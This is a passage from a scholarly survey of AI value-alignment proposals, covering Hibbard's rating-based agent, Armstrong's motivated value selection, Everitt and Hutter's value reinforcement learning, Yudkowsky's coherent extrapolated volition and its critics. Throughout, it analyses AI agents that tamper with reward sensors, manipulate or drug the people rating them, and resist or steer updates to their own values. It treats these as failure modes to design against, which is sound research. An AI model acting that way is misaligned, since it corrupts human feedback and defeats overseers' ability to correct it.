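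Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator, and credits Hutter and Daniel Dewey with noticing versions of it earlier. He proposes having present people judge the future, by replacing *R*(*d*, *z*′, *z*′) with *R*(*d*, *z*₀, *z*′), where *z*₀ is a state history that ends now. If the woman's present self rates the future with the operation at 0.1 and the one with better hospitals at 0.7, the agent improves the hospitals. The agent can't raise its score by changing her later answers, because the score no longer depends on them.

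The repair takes some machinery. The agent runs two copies of the model, one at the present and one at the possible future. It turns the future copy into sights and sounds and passes them to the modelled person in the present copy, who can look around before giving a rating. Since the agent isn't certain of the present state of the world either, it averages over the possibilities:

*R*(*d*, *h*₀, *z*′) = Σ *P*(*z*₀ | *h*₀, *q*₀) · *R*(*d*, *z*₀, *z*′)

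The list of people whose ratings count, *D*, also stays as it was when the agent began to act. Otherwise the agent could gain by creating new people who were easier to please.

The agent may still alter people if their present selves would approve, or if the visit to the future doesn't reveal the alteration. In the book's version, the visit covers only a short interval at the end of the future history, so someone visiting a cheerful town might not learn how its inhabitants became cheerful.

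### Averages and Rawls

The agent now has one rating from each person, and the simplest way to combine them is to take the average. The limits of 0 and 1 put everyone on the same scale, which Hibbard compares to giving each person one vote. He also expects the average to smooth out inconsistencies in individual answers. A person who rates every future the same, whether high or low, has no influence on which future gets the highest average.

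An average rating can be high even when one person is miserable. Hibbard therefore draws on the philosopher John Rawls, whose 1971 theory of justice was an alternative to maximising average utility. Rawls held that people should choose the rules of society as if they did not know their own place in it. One of his principles is that social and economic inequalities must be of the greatest benefit to those who are worst off. Hibbard applies this principle to ratings. Followed strictly, it would have the agent maximise the lowest rating anyone gives, a rule often called "maximin".

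He rejects maximin for the acting agent. Even the most progressive societies help people other than the least contented, so he doubts that it is politically realistic. It would also stall on anyone whom nothing can satisfy, since no action could raise the lowest rating. His compromise is

*u*₀(*h*′, *z*′) = Σ *f*(*R*(*d*, *h*₀, *z*′)) ÷ |*D*|

where the sum runs over the people *d* in *D*, |*D*| is the number of them, and *f* is a function that rises throughout but rises more slowly as ratings increase. An improvement for someone with a low rating then adds more than the same improvement for someone with a high one. Hibbard likens *f* to progressive taxation.

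He does not choose a particular function. One that meets his conditions is *f*(*x*) = *x*(3 − *x*)/2, which leaves 0 and 1 where they are and is three times as steep at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Here is how the three rules judge three futures for a society of three people:

| Future | Ratings | Plain average | Average after applying *f* | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.678 | 0.1 |
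| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.720 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.767 | 0.838 | 0.5 |

The plain average ranks A above B, although A leaves one person wretched. With *f*, B ranks above A. Maximin also ranks B above A, but it ranks B above C as well, giving up a large gain for two people to spare the third a small loss, while Hibbard's rule ranks C above B.

How well the rule protects a minority depends on *f*. With the function above, A beats B when the third person's rating is above about 0.19. With the flatter function *f*(*x*) = *x*(11 − *x*)/10, which meets the same conditions, A beats B by 0.642 to 0.624 even when that rating is 0.1. Choosing between these functions is a moral decision that the design leaves to whoever builds the machine. Hibbard acknowledges the risk of a tyranny of the majority, and notes that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery long survived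 under the American constitution.

### When values have to change

Fixing the raters in the present stops the agent from altering them for its own benefit, but it also makes the agent serve old values for ever. Hibbard expects people to change as they become richer, better educated and more intelligent. He thinks they would find it catastrophic for machines to run the world according to values they had outgrown, just as we would not want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. The acting agent must therefore learn a new model from time to time and put its questions to people as they are by then.

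It must also update the list of people. Hibbard suggests that those already on the list decide by consensus who else counts as human, so that they can admit new kinds of being. When an update moves the point in time from which people judge the future, anyone who has died by then stays on the list with a rating of 0, much as Hibbard's 2008 proposal counted the dead as maximally unhappy.

The agent chooses actions by its current ratings but can foresee that an update will change them. Acting on the new ratings may lead to outcomes that score lower on the current ones, so the agent has a reason to prevent the update. Hibbard shows that an ideal utility maximiser with enough computing power would never choose to change its own utility function. He therefore makes the update part of the agent's definition instead of leaving it as a choice, but the agent still has a reason to interfere with it.

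Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studies this conflict in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), which looks at machines that learn their values while they work. He calls it **motivated value selection** when such a machine manipulates what it will learn. The machine might ask leading questions, question people when they are tired, or choose between two versions of a moral dilemma, knowing that people respond to them differently.

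He takes his main example from a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. A machine assigns a probability of one half to the view that it ought to bake cakes and one half to the view that it ought to cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right before acting. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because their expected value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while that of one cake is 0.5.

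If the machine judges its future conduct by its current values, asking gives it an even chance of baking a cake, worth 0.5, and of causing three deaths, worth 1.5. The average is 1, so it doesn't ask. The mistake is to judge an action by values the machine will no longer have when it acts. If it uses the values it will have after hearing the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

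This correction is not enough. If the machine can predict that the answer will be "cake", asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5. It avoids the question. If cakes were the easier option, it would go to great lengths to hear the same answer. Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. A machine that knows what it will come to value must value it already. In symbols, for every utility function *u*, action *a* and fact *h*,

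E[*P*(*C*(*u*) | *h*, *a*)] = *P*(*C*(*u*) | *h*)

Here *C*(*u*) is the claim that *u* is the correct utility function, *P* is the probability the machine gives that claim, and E is the average over what the machine might learn after taking the action. An answer can still change the machine's values, but the machine cannot expect any action to shift them in a particular direction.

The rule includes the fact *h* because a machine might otherwise steer its values indirectly. Suppose it doesn't know whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, and expects to hear that the harder one is right. That expectation doesn't favor either one, so the machine still considers them equally likely to be right. But once it hears this, it will produce one item instead of three, so it has a reason to avoid the information.

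Armstrong does not know how to build a machine that satisfies the rule, and suspects the rule may be too strong to be useful. He offers a cruder method that makes the machine indifferent to changes in its values. When it switches from a utility function *u* to another, *v*, its total utility becomes

*v* − E(*v* | switch) + E(*u* | no switch)

leaving out a constant. The terms E(*v* | switch) and E(*u* | no switch) are the amounts the machine expects to achieve under each function. If it expects to achieve 10 under the old values and 4 under the new ones, the switch gives it 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, exactly what it would have had without switching. It therefore gains nothing by blocking the change or hurrying it along.

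A machine with this indifference will sacrifice any amount of what it will later value for a tiny gain by its present values. It may also neglect the equipment that updates its values, or build helpers that lack that equipment. Indifference also leaves open which values the machine should come to have, which Armstrong considers by far the larger problem.

### Learning from rewards without faking them

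Everitt and Hutter turn Armstrong's rule into a restriction that a machine could in principle check. In their **value reinforcement learning**, a person rewards the machine, and the machine treats the reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function. For every situation *s* it might bring about, the machine estimates the probability *B*(*r* | *s*) that its sensor will show the reward *r*, and the probability *C*(*r* | *s*), based on its beliefs about the true utility function, that *s* is really worth *r*. If nobody has tampered with the reward, the two probabilities should be equal. The machine may consider only actions after which they are equal for every reward and every situation that might follow.

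For example, a chess machine that can receive −1, 0 or 1 and does not yet know which positions are wins gives a position a one-in-three chance of being worth 1. If it alters its sensor to always show 1, it is certain to see 1. These two probabilities differ, so the restriction excludes the alteration without a designer having to list sensor tampering as forbidden. The same comparison should rule out drugging the person who gives the rewards, provided the true utility function is the one that person had before being drugged.

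Everitt and Hutter prove that, under the restriction, the value of an action *a* reduces to

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) · *C*(*u*) · *u*(*s*)

where *B*(*s* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to situation *s*, *C*(*u*) is the probability that *u* is the true utility function, *u*(*s*) is the value *u* gives to the situation, and the sum covers all situations and utility functions. The reward has dropped out, so the machine has nothing to gain by faking it. Without the restriction, the machine is no better than an ordinary reward maximiser. The authors explain how it can still learn by comparing it to someone checking a fridge for milk. The decision to look should not change one's opinion about the milk, but seeing some should. Taping a picture of milk over one's eyes is the kind of action that the restriction forbids.

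Unlike Hibbard's design, this one doesn't require a model of every person's mind and can learn from ordinary rewards. But the designers have to supply starting beliefs about utility functions that agree with the machine's predictions whenever there is no tampering, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably. The proof also covers only a machine that takes one action and receives one reward. Over many steps, a machine that never updated *C*(*u*) would learn nothing, while one that used its latest beliefs at each step would pursue a slightly different utility function each time, the same difficulty Hibbard faced.

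In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) extend the analysis to machines that are part of the world, where an action may change the machine's own program. They later replaced that report with a 2019 paper on reward tampering.

### Filtering out changes to people

Hibbard gives his own answer to the problem of updating in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) and, at greater length, in his book. A machine with limited computing power cannot work out what it would calculate if it had more, so it can't use the value equation to judge improvements to itself. Hibbard's agent instead learns from experience. It scores the events that followed each of its past actions and learns to predict the score of its next one.

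The scores must come from people at a particular time. If the people living just before each action judge its results, the agent keeps up with changing values, but it may learn that altering people leads to higher scores later. If everyone's ratings instead come from a single date, which the designers move forward now and then, the agent doesn't find that pattern. But it then chooses actions as if the date were fixed, even though its definition includes moving the date, so it may try to remove that part of its definition.

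Hibbard keeps the ratings up to date and gives a score of zero to any action that appears to have raised them by changing the raters. To detect this, the agent takes the events that followed an action and compares how people before the action would rate them with how people at various later times would rate them. Because the events are the same, any difference comes from the people. He proposes three versions of the test, and designers would have to choose one:

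- The later ratings must never be higher than the earlier one.
- The differences must not add up to more than zero.
- The differences must not add up to more than zero when later ones count for more, in proportion to the time since the action.

Suppose people before the action would rate the events at 0.5, and people at three successive later times would rate them at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The later ratings differ from the first by −0.3, 0 and +0.2. The action fails the first test because of the last difference. It passes the second because the differences add up to −0.1. It fails the third because −0.3 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.3. The strictness of the filter therefore depends on which test the designers pick.

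None of the tests can distinguish manipulation from education. If the agent teaches people to enjoy music and they come to rate a musical life more highly, it may receive zero for the lesson, just as it would for drugging them. An action that manipulates people into being harder to please would pass. Hibbard also acknowledges that the filter penalises past actions, so its effect on future ones depends on how well the agent generalises from them. He finds it hard to imagine a proof that the filter would prevent the agent from corrupting human values, and suggests that designers estimate the probability of failure instead.

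### Conceded limits and Russell's three principles

Hibbard argues that the acting agent will avoid what the great majority abhor, including human extinction, but he doesn't prove that it will avoid all unintended behaviour. The modelled people see a future without living in it, so their ratings may be wrong. Nobody could compute the formulas exactly with the resources of this universe, so a real system would have to sample possible futures and break its model into smaller parts. The design also requires a machine to observe everyone closely enough to predict their answers. Hibbard calls this intrusive and says it goes against his somewhat libertarian instincts, but he suggests that people might agree to let the machine model them in return for having their values count. He thinks the greater danger is that militaries and companies will use such machines to compete with one another.

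The paper won a prize for the best safety paper at its conference and then, by Hibbard's account, was largely forgotten. He took some satisfaction in Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which sets out three principles for beneficial machines. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it should begin uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) matches each principle to his own design. The acting agent maximises people's modelled ratings, and it knows nothing about their preferences until the learning agent has built a model by watching and talking with people.

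The match on uncertainty is weaker than Hibbard suggests. Russell advises leaving some probability, however small, for every logically possible preference, and Hibbard says his agent does this through Bayesian reasoning. The learning agent weighs every candidate program but passes only the most probable one to the acting agent. If a program in which people love a new drug has a 60 per cent probability and one in which they hate it has 40 per cent, the acting agent proceeds as if they love it. If they in fact hate it, periodic relearning may correct the mistake, but only after the agent has acted on it.

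Hibbard also concedes in the comparison that his paper should have cited inverse reinforcement learning, an established line of research on inferring what people want from how they behave. He also calls the function *f* "a hack", though he sees no good theoretical answer to the problem it addresses. Russell also warns against using AI to engineer people's preferences. Hibbard agrees, but his design has no rule against it beyond the ratings, and he leaves open how people today would rate a future in which their values had changed.

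## Yudkowsky's proposal: what humanity would want if it knew more

In Hibbard's second design, people as they are now judge the possible futures, so their ignorance and prejudices affect the machine's choices until the next update. Eight years earlier, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had proposed asking what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He wrote the essay for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

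Yudkowsky divided the work of building a safe superintelligence into three tasks. The first is to keep the machine's goal stable while it rewrites itself. The second is to design a goal system that does what its designers think it does, and doesn't, for example, fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. The third is to choose something good for the machine to do. The essay covers only the third task, which Yudkowsky thought was easier than the second. He warned that people would spend too long on it because it is fun to argue about.

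### Decisions and volitions

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his **volition**, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Someone who knew this and handed him box A would be doing as he asked but wouldn't be helping him get the diamond.

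In this example, Fred's decision differs from his volition only because he lacks one fact. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want a safe AI to run. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he might become someone his present self would not recognise. Chance events during that time could also lead him to different answers. His present wishes still have some bearing on the question, because he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

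The machine therefore has to work out what Fred would want after changes that never happen. Yudkowsky calls this extrapolating his volition, and he calls the procedure a "dynamic". It would start from a detailed model of Fred's mind and estimate the result of giving him new facts, having him think for a year or letting him grow up for another fifty. Yudkowsky describes the difficulties using three terms, which he expected to replace with better ones:

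- **Spread** is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can foresee, his volition is spread over both answers.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he would not want a banana once he had one, but would complain if he didn't get one.
- **Distance** measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need a long education before the answer seemed obvious, and at a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

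Yudkowsky did not want people to treat one another according to what they would want if they knew more. He thought someone helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of interfering in their lives "for their own good". He thought a powerful machine needed different precautions. If a genie warns Fred that his wish is deadly, then grants it because Fred tells it to stop arguing, the genie has not helped him.

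### The definition

Yudkowsky proposed that the machine should act on the **coherent extrapolated volition** (CEV) of humankind. He defines this "in poetic terms" as what we would wish under certain conditions, and the definition has eight clauses:

- We "knew more". The machine corrects errors of fact, such as Fred's belief about the boxes.
- We "thought faster". Fred plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought he would prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. The clause also covers thinking better.
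- We "were more the people we wished we were". The machine takes account of how people would like to change their own characters.
- We "had grown up farther together". The machine models people influencing one another, since nobody develops "alone in a padded cell".
- The extrapolation "converges rather than diverges". Where the future depends on decisions that humanity has yet to make, the machine leaves the options open.
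- Our wishes "cohere rather than interfere". The machine acts where people's wishes support one another.
- The machine extrapolates "as we wish that extrapolated", leaving out any desire that people would not want it to count.
- It interprets the result "as we wish that interpreted", which allows it to rewrite or replace the whole procedure.

The clause about the people we wish we were is meant to keep the machine from serving people's worst impulses. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he must stop Steve from hurting others. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so the machine does not count the killing as part of his volition. This result depends on Fred's own hopes for himself, so if he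 were proud of his hatred, the clause would give the machine no reason to discount it.

CEV is a form of ideal preference theory, the view that what is good for people is what they would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Muehlhauser and Helm later recommended such theories as a promising basis for machine ethics.

### Acting only on agreement

Even extrapolated wishes will sometimes conflict, and Yudkowsky did not want to settle every conflict by majority vote. A wish counts for more when more people share it and when they feel strongly about it, and for less when their volitions are muddled or spread. A minor, muddled preference among 60 per cent of humanity might give way to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent. Yudkowsky gives no formula for this, but if the machine multiplied the number of people by the strength of their feeling, the smaller group would win when its members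 cared more than six times as much.

Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In one of his examples, there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He doubts that this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but thinks it probably would justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

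He expected CEV to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest to people. The machine would not need to predict each individual's answer. An approximate model could be enough if it showed with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to a proposal. When there is too much spread and muddle, the machine must leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

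### The reasons for it

The usual alternative was to give the machine a short list of moral principles. Yudkowsky argued that any such list would omit most of what people care about. He imagined human values as a sum of terms, *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*₂₄₅, one for each drive in human psychology. If programmers copied only the first ten, even perfectly, the machine would give no weight to the other 235. It might protect everyone from harm by taking away their liberty. The numbers are illustrative, and Yudkowsky noted that human minds do not actually use utility functions.

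A fixed list would also preserve its authors' moral errors. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and Yudkowsky expected that some of our own customs would horrify us if we understood more. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. CEV is supposed to predict what would horrify us and change the rules now.

He also thought the programmers of the first superintelligence deserved no more say over the future than anyone else. To test this, he imagined that highly competent al-Qaeda programmers were building it and were sincerely afraid of making a mistake. They wondered what advice they could give to an atheistic American Jew doing the same job. The American would ignore them if they told him to follow the Qur'an. But they could advise him not to trust his present opinions, to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more, and to include the whole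 world. They might hope that everyone would then accept Islam, while he hoped for something else. Since each side would want the other to follow this advice, Yudkowsky followed it himself, and he thought it would give the two sides less to fight over.

The argument applies only to builders who fear they may be wrong. It cannot persuade the person Yudkowsky calls Dennis, who believes he should own the world. Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether even the cautious projects would find something to fight over.

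Yudkowsky also wanted people to stay in charge of their future. The machine would take its goals from human minds, and as people became wiser, their decisions would come to match their volitions. Eventually they could govern themselves by direct vote. Until then, the machine could overrule a decision it predicted people would regret. He also guessed that the machine would harm people by arguing with them or showing its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. People would therefore have to accept some decisions made in their name without knowing the reasons.

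### Why it is only a starting point

Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused the question of how a machine should begin with the question of what kind of world people might enjoy living in. He left the earlier passages unchanged and added that CEV is an "initial dynamic", a process for finding out what people would like to replace it with. They might choose a better way of extrapolating volition, a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. The programmers could get some things wrong, as long as their first version was good enough to find a better one.

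This change affected the rules about agreement. If people need a broad compromise to replace a rule, they may never manage to replace the requirement to compromise. Yudkowsky now thought that a side that won strongly enough should be able to rewrite the whole process. This makes mistakes easier to correct but weakens the protection that the earlier rules gave minorities.

He rejected a separate extrapolation for each person for a similar reason. A collective process can decide to give everyone their own wish, but people's separate wishes cannot change the rules for how they interact, so a mistake in those rules would be permanent. The programmers would also have to decide in advance who counts as an individual. A six-month-old infant's volition, extrapolated alone, might not include becoming an adult human, because that expectation comes from the parents, not the infant's mind.

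When a correspondent worried that a collective process would let a majority coerce a minority, Yudkowsky agreed that it could. If 80 per cent of people remained selfish after extrapolation, they might take away the other 20 per cent's say, or allow anyone with a computer to create sentient beings and torture them. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the initial process. He expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote ten, and he thought programmers who decided the result beforehand would be taking over the world.

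Yudkowsky mainly suggested a "Last Judge" as a safeguard, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. This would let the programmers abandon a bad result without letting them adjust it to their taste. But even a good future would contain something shocking. Yudkowsky points out that an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and most abolitionists would have felt the same. The judge would have similar prejudices from the present, and would still have to distinguish moral progress from disaster.

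### Would extrapolated wishes agree?

Yudkowsky expected some agreement because he thought many disputes come from errors of fact or poor reasoning, and others from impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well, so their wishes reinforce each other.

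These reasons make some agreement plausible, but they don't show how much to expect. Two people who know all the facts may still disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety, and further thought may only make each of them more consistent without bringing them closer. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything in the required sense. In that case, the machine could try extrapolating further or taking the steps in a different order, but if it still found no answer, it should fail instead of forcing one.

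In his *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) argued that humanity's wishes would probably fail to converge. A prediction gives a range of possible futures, each with a probability, and there may be no single volition that holds across the whole range. Because the laws of physics are not settled, he found convergence hard to imagine, however powerful the machine was. But CEV does not require as much agreement as this objection implies. We can predict that most people would still object to human extinction, despite this uncertainty about physics. The objection is more convincing for detailed plans, but Yudkowsky's rules already require the machine to hold back there.

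### Hibbard's other objections

Hibbard was more concerned that if the process found no collective volition and shut down, another group could still build a superintelligence by other means. In his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he had already accused the institute of ignoring politics. The institute had predicted in its guidelines that any regulations passed by Congress would be "completely unworkable".

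Hibbard concluded that the institute meant to build the first superintelligence itself, and he thought it had little chance against Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. Even if it succeeded, he expected the American government to seize the project and threaten its staff with prison. He said the government had treated George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977, this way. In a 2006 email, *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard asked whether the institute planned to take over the world before governments could react and, if not, how anyone but a government could enforce the institute's design. Yudkowsky's essay does not answer these questions, because it is about what a careful builder should do and does not cover how to stop a careless one.

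Hibbard also asked what values would guide the machine while it was becoming intelligent enough to predict humanity's volition. By his account, the institute replied that it would build a non-sentient "really powerful optimization process", which would not need such values. He doubted this because human brains and natural selection both depend heavily on reinforcement. Even if he is wrong about reinforcement, the machine has to gather information and use resources before it can predict what people want. Yudkowsky's rule that the machine should stop when uncertain partly addresses this problem, but engineers would have to make the rule work without relying on CEV. Hibbard's surrogate agents leave a similar gap in his 2012 design.

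His other criticisms are less persuasive. He argued that prediction is part of intelligence in general, and that without it CEV is much like his own plan to maximise long-term happiness. But predicting what will happen is different from working out what someone would want in circumstances that never arise. A machine that could predict perfectly that Fred will open the wrong box would still need a rule for whether to serve his decision or his volition.

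Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky mocked machines that confuse people with smiley-faces, yet expected his own machine to recognise human screams. As in the later dispute over smiling faces, the problem is what the machine values rather than what it can recognise. Hibbard objected too that CEV assumes history will reach a final state. Yudkowsky does write of a final outcome for the judge to inspect, but he imagined CEV giving humanity time to grow up.

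Hibbard's last objection was to the institute's hope of proving that a machine's goal would survive self-modification. He cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any sufficiently strong, consistent formal system contains true statements it cannot prove. The theorem does not show that the statement about the machine's goal is one of them. He also relied on Roger Penrose's widely disputed argument that a machine based on a consistent formal system must be less capable than a human.

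### How the set-up affects the answer

Yudkowsky conceded that the programmers' choice of initial process could have a huge effect on the future. Different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard. Suppose people reflect alone before arguing with others in one version, and argue first in another. The same woman might form a firm opinion in the first version and adopt her friends' opinion in the second. If the people changed by each version then voted on which version they preferred, each group could choose the one that had changed them.

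Yudkowsky responded that this would not matter as long as the result was a good place to live. This reply is weak because he wanted to keep the programmers' views out of the result. His stronger argument is that nobody can avoid the problem, because handing the decision to humanity is also a decision, and someone has to choose how to do it.

He was more troubled by the possibility that a detailed enough simulation of a person would itself be a person, and he had no solution to this problem. The programmers could forbid such simulations, but cruder ones might be biased, especially about which simulations are people.

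Counting people also gives them a reason to copy themselves. Suppose a man learns to copy his mind into a computer and makes a trillion copies just before the AI counts everyone. He gives each copy a slightly different experience, so that no two are identical. If there are eight billion other people, they now make up only about 0.8 per cent of the total. Yudkowsky's rules about agreement make this worse, because they give a view more weight when more people share it, and the copies will agree about nearly everything.

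The man might regret the fraud if he knew more and had thought longer, but the designers cannot count on that. If they included only people alive on some earlier date, they would have to explain why growth before that date was fair and growth after it was not, since some groups have always grown faster than others. They could instead count similar minds as one, but that would give less weight to ordinary people who resemble one another and more to eccentrics. Each repair requires the designers to make a moral judgement that they were supposed to leave to humanity.

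### Tarleton's defence and Sotala and Yampolskiy's assessment

Tarleton (2010), in a paper also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, defended the approach as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into a machine. He argued that choosing a theory would raise philosophical and immediate ethical difficulties. He preferred a system that would discover what goals people would want it to have on reflection, though he acknowledged that parts of the proposal were still uncertain or underspecified.

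Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, list five properties that Tarleton considered desirable and thought many different algorithms could have:

- The machine gets most of its goals from human minds while it is running.
- It corrects preferences that rest on false beliefs.
- It revises preferences in the light of reflection.
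- It combines the preferences of a whole group.
- It is the only superintelligence, and it takes control of the world.

Tarleton's list makes the case for CEV less dependent on Yudkowsky's poetic wording, since a designer could reject his definition and keep the properties. It also shows that the last property can be separated from the others. A machine could learn, correct and combine people's preferences without ruling the world, and Hibbard's political objection is to world control.

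Sotala and Yampolskiy call CEV "vaguely defined", but they classify it as a form of value learning, which they consider one of the most promising approaches in the long term. Sotala was judging it as an insider, since he worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To support extrapolation, they give the example of a drug addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. A utility function inferred from the addict's choices would miss the second desire.

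Their doubts are mostly practical. Somebody has to turn the definition into an exact program. On one reading, the program must model everyone on Earth as they become more intelligent, influence one another and choose which of their values to keep. This may require too much computation. Even if the machine eventually got enough computing power, it would have to behave safely from the start, or it might do vast damage before it detected its mistake. Hibbard had raised the same problem ten years earlier.

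The survey also mentions attempts to improve on CEV, including two variants from Goertzel's work. In another attempt, Paul Christiano tried to state more formally how an AI could approximate the values a group of people would settle on if they had unlimited time and resources to consider them.

### Yudkowsky's later position

Yudkowsky came to think that nobody should try CEV on a first superintelligence. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, CEV is the ideal goal for an autonomous superintelligence, but only if its builders are extremely confident that they can give a machine a very complicated goal. Their first advanced system should be a "Task AGI", a general AI that carries out limited tasks. They would use it for some fairly simple act that removed the immediate danger, then attempt CEV with their second system.

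CEV gives the machine an open-ended mission, which is harder to make safe than a limited task. Its definition also refers to itself, and even terms such as "know more" seem to depend on values. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that learns goals, a second layer that uses this ability to work out what people mean, and CEV running on top of both. He thinks it improbable that anyone would get all of this right the first time.

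The new order of work partly answers Hibbard's question about careless builders, since the first AI is supposed to deal with the danger before anyone attempts CEV. But a small group would then be using a powerful machine to change the world before consulting humanity's volition, so the group could not cite CEV as its authority.

According to Arbital, CEV is also useful before anyone can build it, because people who disagree about morality can agree on it while nobody knows what its answer will be. The article compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his preferred figure into an AI, but both might accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence. The comparison is only partial, because the electron has one mass, while Yudkowsky thinks people's extrapolated volitions will probably differ.

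Yudkowsky is less willing than in 2004 to accept that humanity might want nothing coherent. People may never agree about pizza toppings, and the machine should leave those alone. But if it finds that people would in no sense object to being turned into paperclips, he suspects that the designers have defined volition badly. This test is sensible for extreme cases but cannot settle disputed ones, because the designers must already know the right answer to tell that the machine is wrong.

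The article takes the same practical attitude toward people with circular preferences. Someone may prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper can still ask them to choose from all three at once, or let them pick their own topping and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

For the danger of a selfish majority, Yudkowsky now suggests a more elaborate check:

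1. The machine extrapolates the volition of everyone on Earth.
2. It extrapolates the volition of those who contributed to the project, which may only accept or reject the first result.
3. If they reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' volition accepts or rejects the new result. If it rejects that too, the machine shuts down.

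Yudkowsky argues that people who would ignore everyone else cannot fairly complain if others leave them out. In 2004 he had warned against altering the process to get the right result, although he would have allowed the programmers to start again with a different population if the first attempt failed. The new version makes an attempt with a different population part of the plan and gives the contributors a veto, based on their extrapolated wishes, that nobody else has.

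He was more pessimistic in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. The article had suggested combining people's wishes through Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which a small group can use its limited influence on the decisions it cares about most. For example, a few people who care strongly about animals could protect them from a mostly indifferent majority. In the original version of the model, the negotiators know that if they fail to agree, one of them will be chosen at random to become dictator.

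Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who truly wants others to suffer. Suppose such people make up 1 per cent of the population. A dictator from this group is worth −100 to everyone else, and any other dictator is worth +1. Choosing a dictator at random is therefore worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to the majority. They would do better to give the 1 per cent all the world's resources in return for a promise not to hurt them.

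Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a starting point for negotiation. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably intelligent enough to implement CEV. He thought "baseline humans" probably shouldn't attempt it, even with a long time to deliberate.

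## Goertzel and Waser: ethics from general principles and from cooperation

Yudkowsky's CEV takes its standard from human minds, whereas Ben Goertzel and Mark Waser looked for one that would suit any mind, human or machine. Goertzel started from the way patterns persist in nature, and Waser from what allows selfish individuals to live together. Hibbard lists both among those who would base an AI on human values. That description fits Waser fairly well, but it doesn't fit the Goertzel essay that Hibbard lists.

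### Compassion from patterns

In that essay, *Universal Ethics* (2004), Goertzel treats the universe as a collection of patterns that change over time. He says a system shows **pattern-sympathy** if a pattern that has appeared in it is more likely to occur later than it would otherwise have been. For example, a village shows pattern-sympathy for a tune if the chance that people there will sing it next year is 1 per cent when nobody has sung it before, but 60 per cent when somebody sang it this year. The sympathy is continuous if patterns that last for a short time generally also last for a long time.

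Goertzel derives compassion from this in four steps:

1. A mind is a bundle of patterns, and each pattern tends to keep itself going.
2. Many of the patterns in one mind also occur in other minds.
3. Such a pattern lasts longer if more minds contain it, so it has an advantage if it makes those minds protect one another.
4. Minds will therefore come to care about the survival of similar minds.

He thinks this explains why people feel more compassion for those who resemble them. In his view, people also care about those they have long been involved with because the relationship creates new patterns that tend to persist too.

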